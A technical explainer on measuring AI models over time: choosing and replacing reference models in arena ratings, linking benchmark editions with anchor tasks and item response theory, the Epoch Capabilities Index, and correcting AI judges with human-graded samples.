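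o3 did poorly as a reference because it beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two models both lose to o3 on a prompt, the evaluator can't tell from that prompt which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for a pair of models if the two get different verdicts against the reference. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, which had the highest share.

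An evaluator needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a model that wins 55% of them. The benchmark has 750 prompts, but getting 617 informative ones takes 1,372 prompts with o3 as the reference and about 1,010 with o3 Mini.

A very weak reference should fail for the opposite reason, because every model beats it. On AlpacaEval, a second set of prompts, using the old model Falcon 40B as the reference gave a ranking that correlated at 0.60 with the all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.85 for the average reference. The evidence from human rankings is less clear. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models in the main experiment, came close to the average reference with one judge and slightly exceeded it with another. So there is better evidence against very strong references than against weak ones.

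A weak reference model is still harmless in an arena that refits its ratings using all battles. The reference only sets a constant there, so using a different model would not change the ranking. Its strength matters when the evaluator needs to know precisely how far a new model is from it.

### Choosing reference models

The margin on that distance depends on how lopsided the contest is. After n battles in which the new model wins a share p, the 95% margin in points is about

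$$\frac{1.96 \times 174}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

| New model's lead over the reference | Win rate | Battles needed for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4,600 |
| 200 | 76% | 6,400 |
| 400 | 91% | 14,000 |
| 600 | 97% | 39,000 |

A reference near the middle of the models under test is the most efficient choice, but the middle shifts as new models are released. Epoch AI's *Mixtral 8x7B* reports that the model ranked 5th of 33 when it came out and now ranks 204th of 248, so it went from nearly too strong for a reference to far too weak. Don-Yehiya and colleagues similarly note that an evaluator who wants to rank only the leading models needs a stronger reference. They found that a trial with ten prompts and as few as three models is enough to spot the worst candidate references, so evaluators have little reason to choose one without testing it.

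Using several reference models is safer than using one, because a problem with a single reference shifts every other score and leaves no way to tell where the shift came from. Suppose a hosting company serves the reference model with an undisclosed fault that would lower its score by 30 points. Because that score is fixed, all the others rise by 30 instead. If the average of three references is fixed, the others rise by only 10, and the faulty model's score visibly drops relative to the other two references. Arena's agent leaderboard has this protection because it now uses a set of established models. Epoch AI's capability index fixes two scores, which sets the size of a unit as well as the zero.

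Three to five references, spread from the middle of the list to near the top, seem sensible. Choosing them well helps more than adding more. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, using a single randomly picked reference gave an average correlation of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, while using the strongest model, which people tend to pick, gave 0.82.

Open weights are the safer choice, because the evaluator can keep a copy and run it in ten years. Access to a hosted model depends on its owner, and Arena requires developers to keep a listed model accessible for only 30 days after launch. Arena's changelog also has several examples of how unclear a hosted model's identity can be. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It lists the image model Seedream 4 under separate names depending on who hosts it, and it lists the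 September and 17 October versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as two models. An evaluator who fixes "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" at 1600, as Artificial Analysis does for GDPval-AA, has to specify which version.

Besides a reference model's weights, the evaluator has to freeze the system prompt, the reasoning effort, the sampling settings and any compression of the model, because these also affect its answers.

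The main objection to using open-weights models as references is that anyone can download one and train a new model to beat it. Doing so gains a developer little in a full arena, where the reference is one opponent among hundreds. It could gain them a lot where the reference is the only opponent, so in that case the evaluator should keep a second reference that outsiders don't know about. The best open models also trail the best closed ones by some months, so a reference near the very top may have to be a hosted model. That is reasonable for one reference in a set, but not for all of them.

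### Replacing a reference model

In the table above, the number of battles needed for a given precision rises slowly up to a lead of 200 points and steeply after that. An evaluator could therefore start looking for a successor to the strongest reference once the leading models win about three-quarters of their battles against it. GDPval-AA is already past that point, since Claude Opus 5.5 leads the reference by 266 points, which corresponds to an 82% win rate.

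Replacing a reference model requires an overlap in which both the old and new references are active. If the old one is fixed at 1000 and the new one turns out to be 200 points stronger, the evaluator fixes the new one at 1200 before retiring the old one. The overlap should last until there are enough battles, about 6,400 to estimate a 200-point gap with a margin of 10 points. It should also run for several weeks, even if the battles come in faster, because a weekend of students asking for homework help isn't a fair sample of the year's prompts.

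Those battles can be direct, old reference against new, or each can play a set of common opponents. A direct match needs about a quarter as many battles for the same margin of error, because with common opponents each reference has to play twice as many battles as the direct match would take. But any quirk of that one pairing then permanently affects the scale. In the circle of A, B and C, suppose B is the old reference at 1000 and A is its successor. Direct battles put A at 1100. Going through C puts A at 800, because C is 100 points below B and A is 100 points below C. It's worth doing both and comparing the results. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator needs a different successor.

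Whatever error the overlap leaves becomes a permanent part of the scale, and the next replacement adds its own. If each link has an independent margin of m points, then after k replacements

$$\text{margin} = m\sqrt{k}$$

If each link has a margin of 10 points, the combined margin is 20 points after four replacements and 30 after nine, which take three years at three replacements a year. A score of 1500 could then mean anything from 1470 to 1530 on the original scale, a range wider than the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena's text list.

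Errors that are always in the same direction are worse because they add up in full. If voters give each newcomer 5 undeserved points for being fashionable, nine replacements add 45 points.

An obvious safeguard is to bring back the original reference and compare it directly with the latest one. This can produce less chance error than the chain of replacements. If three replacements of 200 points each cover a distance of 600 points, with 6,400 battles per replacement, the chain's margin of error is 17 points. Using the same 19,200 battles to compare the first and last references directly would reduce the margin to 14 points.

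But lopsided contests are very sensitive to careless votes. If one voter in ten clicks at random, a true win rate of 97% shows up as 92%, and a direct comparison measures a 600-point gap as 430. Each 200-point link comes out at 176, so a chain of three gives 528, which is also too small but much closer. A disagreement between the two therefore doesn't necessarily mean the chain is wrong. Keeping each retired reference active at a low rate against its next two successors adds links over moderate distances, which check the chain better than a single comparison with the first reference.

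### Stable ratings at Go

Even perfect reference models would only make the scores stable. The board game Go shows how far a stable score can be from what people take it to mean. Go programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs, and since the late 2010s the best of them have been much stronger than any human professional. Old versions make ideal reference models because they don't change, take little compute to run, and don't depend on voters' moods.

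In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into surrounding a group of stones with a ring of its own, a shape that KataGo misjudged until it was too late to save the ring. The opponent was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. Human experts could learn the trick and use it against KataGo without a computer's help.

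Professionals lose to KataGo, KataGo loses to the attacker, and the attacker loses to amateurs, which is the same circle as A, B and C. KataGo's rating barely reflected this weakness because the programs in its pool didn't play the way the attacker does. Fixing an old version's rating wouldn't have exposed the weakness either, since every program trained by similar methods might share it. The rating accurately measured how KataGo does against ordinary opponents, but it would have been wrong to read it as proof that KataGo understands Go better than people in every position. It took a deliberate search outside the pool to find that out.

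## Linking editions of an evaluation with anchor tasks

Evaluators can link the scores from two editions of an evaluation by including the same reference models in both, or by including some of the same tasks. Exam boards reuse tasks because they can't retest last year's pupils as they were then. In AI, this method suits tests where each answer is right or wrong, such as mathematics or code. Unlike a contest between models, it can also show whether new models do better on the same work.

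The percentage of tasks a model solves depends on both its ability and the tasks' difficulty, so an evaluator has to separate the two to compare models across editions. If last year's best model solved 60% of the tasks and this year's best solves 60% of a new set, the new model is better only if the new tasks are harder.

### Treating a task as an opponent

Testing organisations do this with item response theory, a family of formulas for the chance that a given test-taker solves a given task. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

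$$P(\text{model solves task}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a task in place of the second model. θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both in logits. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance of solving one that is one logit easier. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which model solved which task.

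Many evaluators add two more numbers for each task:

$$P(\text{model solves task}) = c + (1 - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here c is the chance of getting the task right by luck, and the slope, a, is how sharply the task separates models just above its level from models just below it. The extra parameters improve the fit, but slopes don't carry over well from one setting to another. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran about 100 models on the same mathematics questions in 11 languages. Across languages, the rankings of questions by difficulty agreed at 0.53 and the rankings by slope at 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings. This is a good reason to link with the Rasch model unless guessing matters a lot.

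The formula uses only the difference θ − b, so the zero is arbitrary here too. Evaluators often set the zero at the average ability of the models in the current edition. When stronger models replace weaker ones, that average rises, and every task's difficulty falls even though the tasks haven't changed. The size of the drop is how much stronger the new set of models is on average.

### Finding the shift

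Suppose an evaluator keeps 20 of last year's 100 tasks and replaces the other 80. The 20 are the anchor tasks. The evaluator fits the Rasch model to each edition separately, so each anchor task gets two difficulties, one on the old scale and one on the new. Mean linking takes the average difference between them and adds it to every new ability:

$$B = \bar{b}_{\text{old}} - \bar{b}_{\text{new}} \qquad \theta_{\text{old scale}} = \theta_{\text{new scale}} + B$$

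Formulas with a slope need more than this because they leave the unit of the scale open as well. If you double every ability and difficulty and halve every slope, the predictions don't change. Mean–sigma linking therefore also compares how widely the difficulties spread, measured by their standard deviation s:

$$A = \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}} \qquad B = \bar{b}_{\text{old}} - A\,\bar{b}_{\text{new}} \qquad \theta_{\text{old scale}} = A\,\theta_{\text{new scale}} + B$$

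Stocking–Lord linking matches predicted results instead of difficulties. The evaluator uses the old estimates to predict how many anchor tasks a model of a given ability would solve, then converts the new estimates with trial values of A and B and predicts the number again. A computer compares the two predictions at many levels of ability and adjusts A and B until they are as close as possible. This method also uses the slopes and guessing rates, and a badly estimated difficulty does little harm if hardly any model could solve the task anyway. Haebara linking is similar but matches the predictions task by task, so errors on two tasks can't cancel out.

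### A worked example with a leaked task

Here are five anchor tasks with their difficulties in logits:

| Anchor task | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Mean linking gives a shift of 0.6, so a model with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale gets 1.6 on the old one. But four of the tasks differ in difficulty between the two scales by exactly 0.4. Task 5 used to be the hardest and is now slightly easier than task 4, because its answer leaked into the new models' training data. Without task 5, the average difficulties are −0.175 and −0.575, and the shift is 0.4. The leak therefore raises every linked score by 0.2 logits, or about 35 points, including the scores of models that never saw the answer.

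Mean–sigma linking makes the error worse. The leak reduced the spread of the new difficulties, and the method corrects for this as if the unit had changed, giving A = 1.34 and B = 0.74. A model at 2.0 on the new scale then gets 3.42 instead of 2.4, which is about 180 points too high, while a model at −1.0 gets almost exactly the right score. The best models gain the most, and they are the ones people look at. Without task 5, A is 1 and B is 0.4, as they should be.

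Stocking–Lord linking also offers little protection against the effect of task 5. It gives a shift of just under 0.6 when the unit is held fixed and the models' abilities follow a standard normal distribution. The median difference works better because it is 0.4 with or without task 5.

Testing organisations use more elaborate versions of the same idea. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the Duolingo English Test, a human exam whose stock of questions changes constantly. The method first screens the anchors by making a provisional mean–sigma link, dropping the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, and repeating up to five times. It then links each quarter's difficulties with a form of Haebara linking that gives large mismatches less influence than usual.

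With few anchors, such a screen can go wrong because the leaked task distorts the provisional link used to detect it. In the example, the leaked task 5 misses the mean–sigma line by 0.56 logits, but task 4, which did not leak, misses it by 0.47. Duolingo has far more data, with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of people each quarter. Its linked difficulties had a correlation of 0.998 with those from a single analysis of the whole year's data. This shows that the quarterly links add up correctly, but it doesn't test how well the method handles leaks, because the single analysis also assumed that the questions stayed the same.

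### Choosing anchor tasks

The leaked task distorted the shift so much because it was one of only five anchors. Among 20 anchors, the same leak would have moved the shift by only 0.05 logits, about 9 points. More anchors also reduce chance error. If 50 models try each task once in each edition, the differences between old and new difficulties have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 logits from chance alone. The 95% margin on the shift is then about 61 points with 5 anchors, 30 with 20 and 15 with 80. Having each model try each task several times also reduces chance error, but it can't average out the quirks of the particular models in an edition.

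A task's difficulty is hard to estimate when every model solves it or none does. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used anchors to compare how safely models respond to the same harmful prompts in ten languages. They kept only prompts that models answered safely between 5% and 95% of the time, then picked the 40 that behaved most alike across languages. An evaluator who links editions over time should also include some tasks that today's best models usually fail, since next year's models may solve everything else.

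The anchors should cover the same mix of work as the whole evaluation. Suppose an edition is half mathematics and half programming, and the new models are one logit better at mathematics but no better at programming. Their average gain is half a logit, but an evaluator who used only mathematics tasks as anchors would estimate it as a full logit.

Evaluators can keep anchors fully secret only when testing models they run themselves, because sending a task to a hosted model also sends it to the company that runs the model. For hosted models, they need an agreement that the company won't store the prompts or train on them. Publishing a few similar tasks as examples also helps, because people can then understand the test without seeing the real anchors. Replacing some anchors in each edition helps too, but the more anchors evaluators replace, the fewer link distant editions directly. Those editions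 then have to be compared through the ones between them, and the errors of successive links add up, as they do with successive reference models.

An anchor task also has to stay the same in every detail that affects the result, including the time limit, software tools and grading. Even a justified correction turns it into a new task. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that the first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its lower tiers and 40% in the hardest. Epoch adjusts scores on that version for the errors and treats the corrected version as a separate benchmark.

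### Testing whether a task behaves alike for different groups

If equally able members of two groups have different chances of solving a task, testing specialists speak of differential item functioning. A lower pass rate in one group isn't evidence of it, since that group may simply be weaker. The groups could be old and new models, models from two companies, or the same models working in two languages. For each task, the evaluator works out the shift B from the other anchors, converts the task's difficulty in one group to the other group's scale, and compares what is left with the chance error:

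$$z = \frac{(b_{\text{new}} + B) - b_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{SE_{\text{old}}^2 + SE_{\text{new}}^2}}$$

For task 5 in the example, the numerator of z is 0.3 + 0.4 − 1.7 = −1.0. With about 50 models per edition, each difficulty might have a standard error of 0.3, which makes z about −2.4. Chance alone would produce a value that far from zero less than 2% of the time. With 16 models, the standard errors would be about 0.5 and z would be about −1.4, which chance produces often. Even a large leak can therefore go undetected on a leaderboard with few models.

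Evaluators who test many tasks at the usual 5% threshold will wrongly flag about five of every hundred sound ones. Dhar and colleagues limited the expected share of such false alarms among the questions they flagged. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages, and they tested each remaining question for a shift between English and another language. They found that the problems were with particular questions rather than whole languages, so evaluators can fix them by removing those questions.

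Their method of choosing anchors is somewhat circular, since they used the models' results both to decide which questions were stable and to judge the other questions against the stable ones. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem and dealt with it by letting their anchors shift slightly between languages.

The test can find only tasks that are out of line with the rest. If all five answers in the example had leaked and each task had become one logit easier, all five differences would be 1.4. No task would stand out, and the evaluator would report that models had improved by 1.4 logits when the true figure was 0.4. To detect this error, the evaluator would need evidence from outside the anchors, such as new tasks of the same kind that no developer has seen.

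### Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

The most serious objection to putting people and models on one scale of difficulty is that they may find different tasks hard. Suppose an evaluator takes question difficulties from a human exam, and a model solves a question with a difficulty of 2 logits 95% of the time but one with a difficulty of −1 only half the time. The model's estimated ability is 4.9 logits based on the first question and −1 based on the second, so no single number describes its ability.

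Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, measured how far the order of question difficulty for models differs from the order for people. They gave 21 models the questions from four exams, used the Rasch model to calculate how difficult each question was for them, and compared this with its difficulty for real test-takers. For the medical exam, more than 300 medical students had answered each question.

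| Exam | Rank correlation between difficulty for people and for models | All questions: share that 90% of models solved | Hardest third for people: share that 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

These low correlations don't prove that the orders are very different. Three-quarters of the medical questions are solved by nearly all the models, so those questions are almost equally difficult for models, and mistakes by one or two models determine their order. The SAT figures also have only three levels of human difficulty. The mismatch is almost entirely due to questions that are hard for people but easy for models. Most models failed at most 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third for people on any of the exams.

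Another possible cause of the medical result is that the questions, or close copies of them, were in Llama 2 7B's training data. This small model from 2023 got 71% of the medical questions right, which is surprisingly high for such a weak model, but only 23% of the SAT mathematics questions.

Measuring how much probability a model gives to the right answer can get around the ceiling, because that probability can still vary when the model answers everything correctly. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) did this for two medical exams. The best correlations with human difficulty were 0.33 on the licensing exam and 0.39 on PANCE, an exam for physician assistants. On PANCE, using only whether answers were right or wrong gave 0.27 at best. The ceiling therefore explains part of the mismatch, but the correlation is still weak when probabilities are used.

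The correlation also varies by subject. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) made the same kind of comparison and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.56 on one set of reading questions. On some fourth-grade history questions the correlation was negative, meaning that models tended to have lower confidence in the answers that more children got right.

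Twenty-one models is a small sample, but the mismatch persists in larger ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated question difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks, then compared the estimates with labels such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The number of steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. With so many models, chance can't explain the mismatch, but the labels are poor evidence of what people find difficult, since a question from a higher grade isn't necessarily one that more pupils get wrong.

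In the study by Dhar and colleagues, the difficulties of the same mathematics questions for the same models correlated at only 0.50 on average between languages. By comparison, the correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between people and models is weak but not extraordinary.

The objection rules out some uses of anchor tasks. An evaluator shouldn't score models using question difficulties from a human exam, or assume that a model that solves questions most people fail can also do what most people find easy. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab encountered this problem when it placed people on a scale built from models' results and average people ranked above experts.

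Linking two editions of an evaluation for models requires only that old and new models find the anchor tasks hard in about the same order, even if people would rank them differently. An evaluator can test this, and Kordi and colleagues found some support for it. They sorted questions into ten groups by difficulty for older models. Newer Qwen3 models, which weren't used to estimate the difficulties, did steadily worse from the easiest group to the hardest. The evaluator still needs a separate human measure to interpret a linked score.

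### Linking through models that took every task

Evaluators can also turn the method around and link through models instead of tasks. If the same frozen models take both editions, their abilities haven't changed, so any difference between their average scores on the two scales must be the shift:

$$B = \bar{\theta}_{\text{old}} - \bar{\theta}_{\text{new}}$$

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, linked parts of benchmarks this way in a system called ATLAS. They split each benchmark into 6 to 50 parts and fitted each part separately, using 3,467 to 4,680 models, because fitting the formula with slopes and guessing rates to thousands of tasks at once would have taken too long. Each part therefore had its own zero and unit. Because every model had answered every task, the researchers could use mean–sigma linking to rescale the parts so that the models had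 the same average ability and the same spread on all of them.

Models can take every task, unlike people, who get tired and remember questions. Once the tasks are on one scale, though, a new model needs only some of them, and ATLAS picks the ones that are most informative about its ability. On the benchmark HellaSwag, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 tasks, and its ability estimates differed from the full-benchmark estimates by an average of 0.16, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3. This also helps keep the tasks secret, since each model is given only a small part of the stock.

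ATLAS linked parts of the same benchmark at one point in time, so it doesn't show how well the method works across years. Li, Tang and colleagues did test the estimates on newer models and on model families they had left out, and found that the estimates transferred reasonably well.

Frozen models also help when linking editions across years, because a model can't learn an answer that leaked after its training ended. In the worked example, frozen models from the old edition would still find task 5 hard, and linking through them would give a shift of about 0.4. If the anchor tasks gave 0.6, the disagreement would be evidence of a leak. This method works only if the frozen models have no web access, since they might otherwise find the leaked answer. The method also works poorly when the new tasks are so hard that old models fail them all.

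### Holding difficulties fixed and extending the scale

Once evaluators know how difficult the anchor tasks are, they can hold those difficulties fixed and estimate only the ability of each new model. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) do this in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* with a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which has separate scales for refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions and resisting pressure to agree with the user. Nine reference models tried each task 40 times, and Wang, Yu and Zhang kept a task only if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. They then fitted the Rasch model to estimate the tasks' difficulties and held them fixed.

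This assumes that a new model's ability falls within the range covered by the nine reference models. When it falls outside that range, a search program combines simple requests with complications, such as a role-play or a length limit, until it finds tasks that the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then try those tasks too, which puts the new tasks on the old scale.

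The scale gets less reliable as it extends upwards. If the nine models are 2 logits weaker than the new model, they pass each new task 12% of the time, and the standard error of the task's difficulty, estimated from their 360 attempts, is about 28 points. If they are 5 logits weaker, they pass about two of the 360 attempts, and the standard error is about 110 points. The evaluator should add stronger reference models well before the gap gets that large.

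The search could also make a new model look worse than it is. It looks for tasks that are hard for the new model, and some of those will be hard only for that model. These tasks would be easier for the nine reference models, so their estimated difficulties would be too low, and the new model would get too little credit for solving them. Evaluators could check for this by running the search on a different model of similar strength and seeing whether both sets of tasks give the same score.

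Fixed difficulties don't protect against leaks either. If the evaluator in the worked example kept the old difficulties for all five tasks, a model of average strength in the new edition would still score about 0.2 logits too high, because it would get credit for a hard task it had memorised.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same thinking to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts 264 models and 59 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

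$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks at once, rather than linking editions one after another, and the overlaps put them on a common scale. GPT-5 and an early model may share no benchmarks, but they can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, so that every model overlaps enough with the others.

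The two models that Epoch holds fixed are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, and GPT-5, at 150:

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, lists raw capabilities of 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.65 for GPT-5 and 2.51 for OpenAI's o3. Those values would put o3 at 146.7 on the index. Epoch has since changed its fitting method and now lists o3 at 147.1.

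The same gain in ECI points raises the expected score by different amounts on different benchmarks, so the points can't be read like chess ratings. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. Going from 130 to 150 on the index therefore raises the expected score from 4% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but from 23% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024.

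The two fixed models have no margin of error by construction, so any error in their measured capabilities affects every other model's score. The effect grows with a model's distance from the fixed points. If the true gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 10% larger than the measured one, a model listed at 170 should be at about 166. Scores can also move slightly when new results come in for other models, and Epoch AI says it may revisit the two fixed points.

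The biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true and made the assumption for simplicity. The formula still explained 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. This is differential item functioning with whole benchmarks in place of tasks. Epoch's choice of benchmarks could therefore raise or lower a company's models on the index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

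The index also uses each model's best result on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, so its scores may reflect better performance than a user gets from the default setting.

Ho and colleagues found that raw capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which supports reading the index as a measure of something real. But Epoch's current inputs include METR's time horizons, along with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, so repeating the comparison would partly compare the index with itself. A fair test would first refit the index without the human-grounded measure.

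Leaving benchmarks out also helps detect leaks. If developers have trained on one benchmark, the joint fit will split the gain between a lower difficulty estimate for that benchmark and higher capability estimates for the models that benefited. An evaluator can refit the index without each benchmark in turn and see which models' scores fall. A large fall for one company's models could mean a leak or a real strength in that kind of work, and testing them on new tasks of the same kind would show which.

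## Correcting an AI judge with a sample of human verdicts

Linking editions through anchor tasks works only if each answer can be marked right or wrong. A program can do this for mathematics and much code. For reports, legal advice or designs, evaluators often use an AI judge, and its mistakes become part of every score. Running the judge on more answers doesn't correct these mistakes. If the judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers, the sampling error is only about 1 percentage point either way, but the true pass rate could still be 50%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that disagreement between judges also adds error that adding test items can't remove.

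Evaluators can correct an AI judge's score by having people grade a small share of the answers it judged and measuring how far off the judge is.

### Drawing and grading the sample

The evaluator runs the judge on all the answers, then picks a random sample, say 200 of 10,000. Qualified people grade the sample without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict, since either could sway them. They also need time to check the answers, because the hurried graders in the experiments by Wen and colleagues accepted many wrong ones. The evaluator compares the human verdicts with the judge's, corrects the score, and reports a margin of error that accounts for the limited numbers of judged answers and human verdicts.

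An evaluator can send people only the answers the judge was unsure about if the evaluator records each answer's chance of selection and weights the verdicts to match. Without the weights, the judge looks worse than it is. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the similar example of a social media company that hand-labels comments only from selected accounts, such as those with many followers. The judge's errors on those comments may not be typical of the rest.

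Evaluators should also fix the number of human verdicts in advance. If they keep grading until one model is clearly ahead, an ordinary 95% interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that stay valid no matter when grading stops.

These corrections treat the human verdicts as the truth, so the corrected score still contains the graders' mistakes and any change in their standards.

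### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. An AI judge is a test of the same kind, with right answers in place of the disease. Let θ be the true share of right answers, q₁ the share of right answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate p is then made up of right answers it passes and wrong answers it fails to reject:

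$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + \theta\,(q_0+q_1-1)$$

Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, and a model is right half the time. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 45 of the 50 right ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, so the model scores 60%. The correction gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.

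The formula also works for win rates if θ is the share of battles in which people prefer model A.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with the same error rates to show that the bias depends on the model's true accuracy. The judge overrates any model that is right less than 75% of the time and underrates any that does better. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, and its true lead of 40 points over the first model shrinks to 24.

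Suppose a new model is also right half the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing and the judge rejects only 60% of them. The judge passes 45 right answers and 20 wrong ones and reports 65%, a rise of 5 points with no real gain. An evaluator who still uses the old error rates gets (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 58%. That is closer than 65% to the true 50%, but the false gain has grown from 5 points to 8, because dividing by 0.60 magnifies any error in the rates.

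### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference or PPI, doesn't need the two error rates. Anastasios Angelopoulos, later one of Chatbot Arena's organisers, introduced it with colleagues in 2023. It takes the judge's pass rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and AI verdicts in the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \bar J_{\text{all}} + (\bar H_{\text{sample}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}})$$

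If the judge passes 60% of all answers and 62% of the sample, and people pass 52% of the sample, the estimated human pass rate for all answers is 60 + (52 − 62) = 50%. The sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of good answers than the full set, and the subtraction corrects for that.

When the judge is poor, the difference is so noisy that the estimate can be worse than the human average alone. A tuned version called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

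$$\hat\theta = \bar H_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{all}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}})$$

The judge has no influence when the weight λ is 0, and the result is ordinary PPI when λ is 1. The evaluator estimates the best λ from the data.

The Rogan–Gladen margin has to cover three uncertain quantities, namely the judge's pass rate and its two error rates:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{1.96}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

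Here n is the number of judged answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the human sample. For the first model in the example, with 10,000 judged answers and 200 human verdicts split evenly between right and wrong, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 1.0 |
| Human verdicts alone | 50% | 6.9 |
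| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | 9.1 |
| PPI | 50% | 6.1 |
| PPI++ | 50% | 5.5 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the plain average of the 200 human verdicts, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge here. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct more than 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise than human verdicts alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. This holds when the human sample is drawn at random from the same answers.

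They also tried the methods on real arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using two AI judges and human votes on a random tenth of the battles. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. That tenth contained only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula, averaging those votes alone gives a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were so weak on these battles that using them does not seem to have reduced the number of human votes needed.

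A simpler method often does as well. The evaluator groups the answers by the judge's verdict, has people grade a sample from each group in proportion to its size, and combines the human averages in the same proportions. In the example, people would grade 120 of the answers that the judge passed and 80 that it rejected. They would find about 75% of the first group and 12.5% of the second to be right, which gives an overall estimate of 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%. The margin is 5.5 points, the same as for PPI++, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate a weight.

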